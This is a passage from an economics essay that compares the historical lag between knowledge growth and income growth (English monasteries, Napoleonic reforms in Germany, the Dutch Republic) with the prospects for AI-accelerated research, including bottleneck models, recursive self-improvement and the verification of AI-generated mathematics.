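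*The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015) used this difference to compare English parishes. It measured each parish's exposure using a survey of monastic incomes that Henry had commissioned shortly before the seizure. The more exposed parishes later had more gentry, higher farm yields and more agricultural patents. In 1831 a smaller share of their men worked in farming, and in 1838 they were more likely to have a textile mill.

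The timing fits much better than it does for 1688, since land sales began about sixty years before productivity started to rise. Parishes in the same country also shared a king, a Parliament and most of the available books, so national differences can't explain the results. But monks may have chosen good sites, such as places with fast streams that later powered mills. Comparing parishes also doesn't show how much England as a whole gained. If a mill owner built in a former monastic parish instead of the one next door, the first parish looks more industrial but the country has the same number of mills.

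The case also fits awkwardly with North and Weingast's argument that taking property from its owners discouraged investment, because Henry created a market in land by doing exactly that. The ability to buy and reorganize land seems to have helped here, even though its previous owners had turned out to have no security.

Parliament later changed land rights on a large scale through enclosure, which replaced common fields and shared rights with separate private farms. Karl Marx believed that enclosure robbed villagers of their land and so supplied industry with workers. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (2024) tests his claim and compares wheat yields, land inequality and the location of textile mills in parishes that Parliament did and did not enclose between 1750 and 1830. A reform such as enclosure may raise output while taking rights away from many people.

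### French rule and German patents

After 1792 French armies occupied much of western and northern Germany, some of it for 19 years. The French dissolved guilds, ended serfdom, let peasants acquire land and introduced the Code civil, a body of law that treated citizens equally. Donges and colleagues used these reforms to estimate how institutions affected invention around 1900.

For each of 881 counties, they averaged the number of years since each of the four reforms. In the Rhineland in 1900, for example, the Code civil was 98 years old, the end of serfdom 102, land reform 96 and the end of the guilds 105, an average of 100.25. They compared this average with valuable patents per head, counting a patent as valuable if its owner had paid to renew it for at least ten years.

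Prosperous places might have reformed sooner on their own, so Donges and colleagues used the length of French occupation to predict when the reforms came. Each extra year of occupation was associated with about 1.6 more years under the reforms, or about 30 more years for the full 19 years of occupation. They estimate that these 30 extra years raised patents per head by 122 percent of the county average. The Code civil and the abolition of guilds seem to have mattered more than the other two reforms, although their effects are hard to separate because the reforms usually arrived together.

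The method works only if the French did not pick the most promising regions. Donges and colleagues argue that Napoleon wanted a buffer against Prussia and Austria, and they show that distance from Paris predicts the length of occupation far better than coal, rivers or large towns do. They also note that after Napoleon's defeat Prussia asked for Saxony, which had never been under French rule and was considered one of the richest parts of Germany. The other powers instead gave it Rhineland-Westphalia, which by 1900 was considerably more inventive than Saxony.

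Occupation may have affected patenting in other ways, for example by merging tiny states into larger markets. The estimate stays large after adjusting for market integration, and counties on the French border, which should have gained most from French ideas and trade, did not have more patents than others. But eighteenth-century Germany had no patents, so nobody can check whether the occupied counties were already as inventive as the others before the occupation. In a 2016 article, Michael Kopsidis and Daniel Bromley also questioned whether the French Revolution caused German industrialization. The German study still seems to us the best evidence that rules affect invention, because an outside army imposed the rules.

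Napoleon was an emperor with few limits on his power, yet he opened German trades to newcomers more thoroughly than many local rulers did. This is not evidence that parliaments mattered, because a country can have limits on its ruler or open access to trades, either one without the other.

### The Dutch had knowledge and good institutions

The Dutch Republic is the hardest case for the view that knowledge and good institutions together are enough to start modern growth. It had a large book trade and scientists such as Christiaan Huygens. Merchants dominated its government after the revolt against Habsburg Spain in the 1570s. Interest rates fell after 1600 to about a third of their level before the revolt. According to North and Weingast, Holland was borrowing £5 million long term at 4 percent when the English Crown could get only small short-term loans, at between 6 and 30 percent. *Escaping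 poverty* (Vries 2013) names the Republic and Great Britain as the wealthiest countries of the pre-industrial world in the eighteenth century, but places the start of modern growth in Britain.

The order of events also fits the institutional thesis poorly. Holland's main rise in income per head came in the sixteenth century, mostly while the Habsburgs ruled or the Dutch were still fighting them. Income per head then stalled, although merchants were in power and credit was cheap. The new institutions did help Holland raise far more tax and support a growing population.

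Acemoglu and colleagues did not investigate why the Dutch failed to industrialize early, but they suspect that rule by a small elite may have contributed. Political leaders came from the 6 to 8 percent of urban households that earned more than 1,000 guilders a year. Rich merchants who had secured their own rights had no obvious reason to welcome new competitors.

This may be correct, but it changes the thesis. If Dutch institutions count as good when the Republic is rich and bad when it fails to industrialize, no country could be evidence against the thesis. Testing it requires specifying in advance which rules matter, such as free entry into manufacturing, and then comparing those rules in Amsterdam and Manchester.

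Another possible explanation is that the Dutch had good institutions before there was enough useful knowledge to invest in. That would explain the seventeenth century fairly well, since nobody could build a cotton mill then. It explains less about the decades after 1780, when Dutch investors could have bought British machines or hired British mechanics, as the French did. By then the Dutch probably lacked something else, such as cheap coal, a large home market or enough metalworkers, but it is impossible to tell which from one country alone.

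The Dutch record therefore suggests that knowledge and good institutions, in the usual broad sense of those words, are not sufficient for a takeoff. It does not show whether both are necessary.

### How to test whether knowledge and institutions are complements

Two inputs are complements if each makes the other more productive. If institutions were the missing ingredient, then knowledge and good institutions must be complements, with knowledge yielding little under bad rules and much more under good ones. Britain had both in 1800, but that does not show that they were complements. The following table gives hypothetical figures for the number of useful inventions per year in four regions.

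| Region | If the effects simply add up | If they are complements |
|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge, bad institutions | 10 | 10 |
| Much knowledge, bad institutions | 15 | 15 |
| Little knowledge, good institutions | 15 | 15 |
| Much knowledge, good institutions | 20 | 30 |

The region with both more knowledge and good rules does best in either column, so we can't tell from its success which column is right. More knowledge brings 5 extra inventions under bad rules in both cases, but under good rules it brings 5 if the effects simply add up and 15 if they are complements. A historian therefore has to compare how much knowledge adds in places with different institutions.

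Whether knowledge and good rules appear to complement each other can depend on whether one measures the increase in inventions as a number or as a percentage. If the last region had 22.5 inventions, more knowledge would add 50 percent under either set of rules, but that would be 5 inventions under bad rules and 7.5 under good ones. The inventor's condition implies a similar pattern because it multiplies the gain from an idea by the share the inventor can keep. A study that compares only percentage increases could therefore miss a real complement.

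Acemoglu and colleagues ran a test of this form, but with trade in place of knowledge. In a 2017 draft of their German study, Donges and colleagues found that better institutions did less for innovation where social norms were conservative or finance was poorly developed. They also found that the occupation reforms had an especially large effect on chemical and electrical patents, which were more than two and a half times as common in the longest-occupied counties as in unoccupied ones. These industries relied heavily on science, so good institutions may matter more where knowledge is advancing fast. This is only indirect evidence, because the study compares types of patents rather than places with more or less knowledge. Donges and colleagues found no link between patents and the presence of intellectual elites before the occupation.

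Germany would be a good place to test directly whether knowledge and institutions were complements. Cinnirella and colleagues found a greater number of valuable patents where eighteenth-century economic societies had more members, and the length of French occupation varied across much of the same territory. If the two were complements, each extra member should be associated with a larger increase in patents in counties that the French reformed early than in counties that kept their guilds.

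## What the lag implies for AI that speeds up research

European books, letters and experiments multiplied for centuries before most people were much better off. By analogy, a surge of discoveries made with AI might also do little for incomes. Whatever kept new knowledge from raising incomes in early modern Europe may also operate when AI speeds up research, or a different obstacle may have the same effect.

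The argument shows that such a disappointment is possible, but not how likely it is. The starting points also differ, because before 1800 the question was whether income per head would start to grow fast at all. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that American growth has been steady at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. If AI failed to raise that rate, it would be disappointing, but growth would not return to the stagnation of 1500. How far the analogy holds depends on which causes of the old lag are still present.

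| Explanation of the historical lag | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|
| Incomes rose more than estimates show | Partly. GDP still measures new and free goods poorly |
| Population growth absorbed the gains | Hardly. Higher incomes no longer bring larger families |
| Knowledge had to reach a threshold | Possibly. Some uses of AI may not pay until it is cheaper or more reliable |
| Theory and craft were far apart | Partly. Research and industry are now closely linked, but many ideas still need physical tests |
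| Knowledge was costly to find and understand | Mostly not. AI can search, translate and explain, but much know-how is unwritten |
| Skilled people were scarce | Unclear. AI may supply the skill, or people who can use AI well may be scarce |
| Institutions blocked new methods | Yes. Licences, permits and local opposition can still cause delay |

Population growth is the explanation for the lag that applies least to AI, because AI systems would add to output without adding to the number of people who share it. The outlook for wages is less clear than for GDP per head, because AI systems that do the same work as people increase the supply of labour, much as a growing population did.

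AI's effect on shortages of skill is harder to judge. England took about two centuries to build up the metalworkers who made the first textile machines, whereas a company can copy a trained AI system as often as it can pay for the computing. That would end a shortage of people who can analyse data or write code, but not of people who can repair a pump. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, expects a different shortage, of workers who know both their own field and how to use AI. His preliminary evidence comes from the social sciences and humanities. After the language model BERT was released in 2018, the share of AI experts rose more in subfields that already had more of them, though this doesn't show that those subfields also made more discoveries. His model assumes that AI assists workers but never replaces them, so the shortage would matter less if AI systems came to need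 little expert guidance.

*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a sceptical essay in The Gradient written before OpenAI trained GPT-5, identifies unwritten know-how and legal barriers as the main obstacles. Some of its technical doubts are out of date, but its examples of social barriers remain relevant. London Underground train drivers earned close to twice the national median, although the technology to replace them wholly or partly had existed for decades. Housing, energy, transport and healthcare, where regulation and physical work slow change, made up more than a third of American GDP. Local opposition can also affect AI directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

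### Ten times the ideas and the same tests

Ideas and tests are complements in research, so AI may greatly improve one and still raise the number of useful findings only a little. The size of the increase depends on how the stages of research combine.

Oettl divides research into choosing a question, finding an idea, designing something specific and testing it. He writes research productivity as

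ω = α × β × γ × δ

with one factor for each stage, in that order. New knowledge per year is ω times the stock of existing ideas times the number of researchers. In drug discovery, the question is which disease target to pursue, the idea is a way of acting on it, the design is a particular molecule, and the tests are clinical trials, which take over ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. AI has improved the search for molecules most, so trials have become the bottleneck. Software is different because most of its tests also run on a computer, and AI can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times without touching anything physical.

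Suppose idea generation becomes ten times as productive and testing stays the same. In Oettl's formula, β rises tenfold, and so does research productivity. Another tenfold improvement in idea generation would multiply research productivity by ten again. Because the formula multiplies the stages together, a weak stage lowers the total but doesn't reduce the percentage gain from improving another stage. The formula therefore doesn't produce the bottleneck Oettl describes, in which any one stage can constrain the whole process.

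There is a limit if the costs of the stages add up. Suppose a laboratory spends £50 on finding each idea and £50 on testing it. AI cuts the first cost to £5, so a tested idea now costs £55 instead of £100, and the same budget pays for 1.82 times as many. In general, if testing was a share *s* of the original cost and idea generation becomes *m* times as productive, then

gain in tested ideas = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / m)

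However large *m* becomes, the gain can't exceed 1/*s*.

| Testing's share of original cost | Gain from tenfold better idea generation | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

After the improvement in the £100 example, testing accounts for 91 percent of the cost. A second tenfold improvement in idea generation would cut the cost only from £55 to £50.50, raising output by another 9 percent.

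This calculation assumes that the laboratory can spend what it saves on more tests. If the number of hospital beds or trial patients is fixed, the laboratory can't run more tests, and the extra ideas wait to be tested. But AI could also make the ideas better. If it helps chemists pick drug candidates so that two in ten pass their trials instead of one, the same number of trials produces twice as many drugs. In that case the stages do multiply, as in Oettl's formula, until every candidate passes.

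### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to the production of both goods and ideas. They treat output as the result of many tasks, all of them essential, and use σ to measure how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, while the output of every other task stays the same. GDP is then multiplied by

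(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The next table applies this formula to software, which is about 2 percent of American GDP, and to all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third.

| σ | GDP gain from infinitely productive software | GDP gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At 0.5, the gain from software is about equal to its share of GDP, much as the gain from cheap books depended on how little people spent on them. The result for cognitive work also assumes that other output doesn't change, which means the replaced workers produce nothing. If they all moved to the remaining labour tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour on those tasks would double. At a σ of 0.3, the gain would then be about 48 percent, much larger but still finite.

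These figures are for a fixed set of automated tasks. Over time, growth comes from moving more tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. Jones and Tonetti estimate that freezing automation at its 1950 level would have eliminated 87 percent of productivity growth in American private business up to 2023. Their measure of automation is the weak point, because they got it by asking ChatGPT what fraction of each task machines did in each period. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

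In two simulated futures, automation speeds up research, and research speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always require people. No economy can have infinite income, so the model is no longer usable at that point. If 5 percent of tasks always need people, perfect automation of the rest multiplies output by about 3.6, and growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

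The paper is a preliminary draft, and its figures have changed between versions. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) quotes 13 percent growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario. It predicts at least 30 percent instead, because its author expects automation sooner.

The computer is a more recent example of the same problem. Jones observes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. AI may be able to make some of those decisions too, so this example is better evidence of why faster calculation wasn't enough than of what AI can't do.

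### Aiming research at the bottleneck

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti's model has only one stock of ideas, which raises productivity in every task according to a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would have a strong incentive to work on the tasks that hold everything else back. In the laboratory example, once AI has made ideas cheap, halving the cost of a test would reduce the total cost of a tested idea from £55 to £30. The same budget would pay for 83 percent more tested ideas, while further improvement in idea generation could add at most 10 percent.

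Economic history supports Coey's point to some extent. Coal made the English economy less dependent on land, but this change was already well under way in 1700, a century before the takeoff. An incentive to remove a bottleneck doesn't determine how long removing it takes. A trial that measures whether patients survive for ten years can't finish in one year, although better early signs of a drug's effect might reduce the need for such trials.

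Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model. Firms could invest in more of them, which would ease the shortage caused by the slow growth of human labour. He thinks AI may also improve people's work on bottleneck tasks, whereas machines in the model either replace a worker or leave that worker's task alone. Both changes are reasonable, but he has not built a model that includes them. Digital workers would also do little for tasks that require a body or a legal signature.

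### When AI improves AI

AI research may be one of the few fields in which AI can speed up every stage, since the researchers' product is itself software. Better AI could then help build still better AI, and the process might continue without more people or more computing. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their simplest calibration it requires

return to research × response of research effort to better AI × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

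They estimate the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. When efficiency triples, a given level of capability takes a third of the computing. To keep up the pace, research effort must double each time efficiency doubles. They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, so each point must raise research effort by about 15 percent.

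The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points. That is a productivity gain of 9 percent per point, so a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only about 48 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger. They also think the engineers very likely overstated their gain. If AI had only doubled their productivity, the gain would be about 4 percent per point.

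The conclusion depends heavily on the estimated pace of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate for the first phase of training, but they also list an estimate of tenfold progress a year for the whole training process. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort still only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7 percent a point, which 9 percent would exceed. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, calls the calibration "very loose" and says a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out.

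Even a real acceleration might not reach the rest of the economy. AI could become very good at work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, without improving much at the messier tasks on which most output depends. This would resemble Europe before 1750, when astronomy advanced a great deal without making spinning more productive. The acceleration might also stall. If training requires computation for two processes and AI reduces the amount needed for only one, the other will limit further gains, as costly tests do in the laboratory.

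### The same history as an argument for explosive growth

Other writers have used long-run history to argue that AI could make growth much faster. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. Income per head in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, but growth in world output sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years. Davidson explains both facts by a feedback loop between population and ideas, much like the one in Kremer's model. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI systems could restore it if they also produced ideas and higher output paid for more AI systems.

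On this view, the centuries before 1800 were the slow early part of an acceleration, so they give no reason to expect AI to disappoint. The English evidence fits this view poorly, because there is no sign that technical progress in England followed population. The loop may still have worked worldwide, but the global data are too poor to test it well.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reach a more cautious version of the same conclusion. They think AI that could broadly replace human labour might plausibly make growth ten times as fast, partly because firms could increase an AI workforce much faster than a human one. They review nine objections and find none decisive, but they think high confidence is unwarranted. They say some inputs may be hard to increase quickly, including land and energy, which were two of the main limits on production before coal.

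The historical part of this case was already in dispute. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), an informal study of the premodern evidence, Ben Garfinkel questioned what we can learn about the future from long-run growth. Much of the later debate was about whether growth sped up smoothly as the world economy expanded or changed in separate episodes such as the Industrial Revolution. If it changed in episodes, their causes matter more than the overall growth curve, and AI would speed up growth only if it had an effect similar to those causes.

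In a reply to Garfinkel, one commenter estimated how strongly growth responded to the size of the economy. If the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power B, any B above zero means that growth speeds up as output rises. He put B at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BCE, so a doubling of output would raise the growth rate by 46 percent. A curve fitted to so few reliable observations can't rule out separate episodes of acceleration, and it can't show whether bottlenecks might stop the next one. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a blog post sympathetic to the view that growth accelerated smoothly, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

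### Why the number of years does not carry over

Even if knowledge produced with AI faces the same obstacles as early modern knowledge, the delay could be far shorter than 350 years. The loom whose development cost had to fall by three quarters took 277 years to become profitable because the cost fell by half a percent a year. If AI made the cost fall by 5 percent a year, the loom would become profitable in 27 years.

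Other parts of a delay don't shrink when research speeds up. If the loom also needs a ten-year safety approval, faster research cuts the total wait from 287 years to 37. If research then sped up enough to halve the cost every year, developing the loom would become profitable after two years, and the approval would make up ten of the twelve years of waiting. We can infer little from the historical total about how long such fixed steps last today, because most of it came from processes that now run at different speeds, such as the spread of ideas among scholars and the training of mechanics.

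Electricity is a closer comparison, because the economy it entered already had engineers, banks and large firms. Oettl cites the historian Paul David's finding that factories became much more productive only 30 to 40 years after the dynamo, or electric generator. At first, owners put electric motors in buildings laid out around a central steam-driven shaft, and gained little. The large gains came when they built single-storey factories arranged around the flow of work. Firms can change software faster than they can replace buildings, so AI may raise productivity sooner, but a hospital or a drug regulator could take as long to reorganize as the factories did.

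## Whether AI's research output is reaching the economy

AI has so far increased the amount of research far more than the use of that research, and no effect on national productivity is clearly visible yet. In Europe after 1450, knowledge also grew long before incomes took off. But AI that can do original research is too new for anyone to know whether another long lag has begun.

Before an idea affects incomes, someone has to produce it, someone has to check it, and firms or other researchers have to put it to use. Output per hour can rise only after that. The table lists the main measures at each stage, with the nearest equivalent in the historical record.

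| Stage | Measure today | Nearest historical equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Research papers, proofs, software releases | Printed titles |
| Checking | Formal proofs, expert review | None, since catalogues count true and false books alike |
| Use | Downloads | Copies sold |
| Use | AI companies' revenue | Spending on books |
| Productivity | Output per hour | Productivity and GDP per head |

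Only output per hour resembles income, and it is also the measure that is hardest to connect to AI.

### More papers and more proofs

Scientists who use AI publish more. According to Oettl's summary, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences and found that scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers as others, received 4.8 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) also found that scientists using AI wrote more papers. The threefold difference probably overstates AI's effect, because productive and well-funded scientists may be the first to adopt new tools.

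Three times as many papers do not contain three times as much knowledge. Hao and colleagues found that the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent and that follow-on engagement between scientists fell by 22 percent. Oettl suggests that AI may be drawing attention towards established problems. If so, the number of papers overstates the growth of knowledge, much as new editions of old books inflate a count of titles.

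The most striking increase is in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, nearly all written by a model it had not yet made public. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of the company's premium service, ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost per result at $100 to $1,000. They report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 percent.

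Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so about one in eleven led to a published result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost about eleven times as much as a single attempt, or $1,100 to $11,000, which is still very little for an open research problem.

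The success rate also depends on who chooses the problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, fixed a list of 68 open problems and accepted only answers a computer could check. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 percent. OpenAI's October results came from a different model, so the two rates don't contradict each other. But OpenAI has not published the problems its model failed to solve, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks it should, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Without that list, outsiders can't judge how hard the average problem was.

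### How much of the mathematics anyone has checked

A computer can check a proof if someone translates it into a formal language such as Lean, which breaks the argument into very small steps. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of the October results, or about 156 of the 372, had a complete Lean proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at only about a third. OpenAI published only ten results in August, and it reported in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it had helped to formalize the proofs. If all ten had formal proofs, the number of results it published grew 37-fold in two months, while the number with a formal proof grew about 16-fold.

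Experts need to check the remaining results. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error in one also undermined the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof.

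Lean can confirm that a formal proof establishes the statement written in the code, but people still have to check that this is the statement mathematicians care about. If someone encoded the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but covered only even numbers up to 100, Lean would accept a proof of that easier version. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

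In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but with a different argument.

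Machine checking is improving so fast that the shortage may not last. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and by November could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spanning tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. The organization that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

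No person can read a proof of that length, so mathematicians may know that a result is true without learning anything from the argument. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that almost no human had understood any of the October proofs when OpenAI released them. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on one of the problems, yet she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Mathematicians often reuse the method of a proof more than its conclusion, so a result that nobody understands is hard to build on, as Lind's cure for scurvy was.

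### Frey's verification tax

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies technology and work at Oxford, expects checking to limit AI's benefits far beyond mathematics. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he argues that earlier digital tools mostly sped up calculation and the search for information. A spreadsheet could contain bad data, but it did not invent arithmetic. AI produces finished-looking text and code that may be wrong in plausible ways, so anyone accountable for the result has to check it. Frey calls the cost of this checking the "verification tax":

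net time saved = time saved on the draft − time spent checking it

Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a brief. AI drafts it in one hour and the lawyer checks it in six, which saves three hours. Instant drafting would save only one more hour, while halving the checking time would save another three.

Frey cites two studies that fit his argument. In customer support, where problems are standard and answers easy to judge, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent. In a randomized trial, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 percent longer with AI, partly because they had to review and correct its code. That trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much today's systems help programmers. Frey also worries that if firms let AI write first drafts and hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts, they will later have fewer experts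 who can check its work.

Frey's argument is strong for work in which mistakes are serious and hard to detect, such as law and medicine. It seems too pessimistic as a forecast for the whole economy, because Frey assumes that people will have to keep doing the checking. In mathematics, machines have taken over much of the checking within a few months. Senior lawyers already check what junior lawyers write, so only the additional checking that AI requires reduces its benefit. The burden of this extra checking will probably differ greatly between fields, as the cost of testing does.

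### From published results to use

Software is a good place to look for a gap between production and use because developers can release it at almost no cost. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match. If both percentages apply to the same developers, activity rose to 2.8 times its old level and releases to 1.3 times, so releases per unit of coding activity fell by more than half.

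The extra code may still have been useful. Developers may have put more into each release, and programs that firms write for their own staff may never appear in public download counts. People also have limited time to try new software, so downloads could stay flat while the programs they choose get better. But a count of coding activity would have been a misleading measure of how much new software people were using.

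The October mathematics is even further from practical use. One result concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Since the 1960s, the best methods for *n* data points have taken a number of steps proportional to n × log n. The new method reduces this to roughly

n × (log n)^0.9999999999999

For a billion data points, log n is about 30 in base 2, so the formula gives a saving of less than one part in a trillion. Any extra overhead in the new method would cancel that saving. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he expects some to follow once mathematicians understand the ideas behind them.

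Another result, a method for multiplying grids of numbers called matrices, could matter more because AI systems spend much of their computing time multiplying them. With the method taught in school, doubling the length and width of the grids multiplies the work by 8. With the new method, which has an exponent of 2.25, it multiplies the work by 2^2.25, or about 4.8. But *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, quotes a comment that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice, so for now it resembles the idle factories in Hansen and Prescott's model.

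Researchers, however, began using some of the results almost immediately. The October release includes a partial result towards the Riemann Hypothesis, which four other manuscripts in the release cite. Leech and colleagues also point to a follow-up paper. Ideas took far longer to spread among early modern scholars, so this part of the lag has largely disappeared.

Some uses of AI in research and design already have practical value. Oettl's example is chip design, where AI can lay out circuits in hours instead of months. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, replaces years of laboratory work with a calculation that takes seconds. But a new chip still has to be fabricated and tested for reliability, and a drug based on a predicted protein shape still needs clinical trials.

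### What the productivity figures can show

American output per hour grew at an annualized rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Frey's article. During the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, it grew by about 3 percent a year. Frey prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of firms temporarily working their staff and machines harder, and that measure shows growth of only 0.2 percent.

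The two figures are only partly comparable, because the first is one quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate and the second is growth over a whole year. Part of the difference may therefore come from the period rather than the method. Both figures also predate the mathematical results and most of the AI systems discussed here, so they can't show whether any of that work has raised productivity.

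Neither figure separates AI's effect from that of other causes, such as new equipment or a shift of workers between industries. Other causes could have raised productivity by 3 percent without AI, or held growth to 0.2 percent even if AI contributed to it. To measure AI's effect, economists would have to compare firms or industries that adopted it with similar ones that did not.

A large effect on one occupation can also be too small to see in the national average. Oettl cites an estimate by Crane and Soto (2026) at the Federal Reserve that the United States has about 500,000 fewer coders than earlier trends predicted. The number of coders has not fallen, but it is growing much more slowly. If AI caused the whole shortfall, the remaining coders produced as much software as the predicted number would have, and the 500,000 people who would have been coders took average jobs elsewhere, output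 would rise by roughly 0.3 percent in an economy with about 160 million workers, or 0.1 percent a year over three years. A gain that small can't be detected in quarterly figures that swing by a percentage point or more.

### Revenue, adoption and the short time so far

AI companies' revenue and the number of firms using AI have both risen fast. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than the number of manuscripts, because customers are unlikely to keep paying for something that does nothing for them. But revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain. A firm that spends £1 million on AI and saves £1 million in other costs is no better off, although the AI company's revenue has risen by £1 million. Some of the spending must also be on experiments that firms will later abandon.

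The lack of a visible effect on productivity is weak evidence about whether AI will eventually transform the economy. The gains from electricity and computers took decades to appear, so we would expect two or three years of flat figures either way.

If AI-written software is valuable, downloads or firms' own use of it should begin to catch up with releases well before national output per hour changes. A practical test of the October mathematics would be whether engineers find a matrix size at which the new multiplication method saves computing time.
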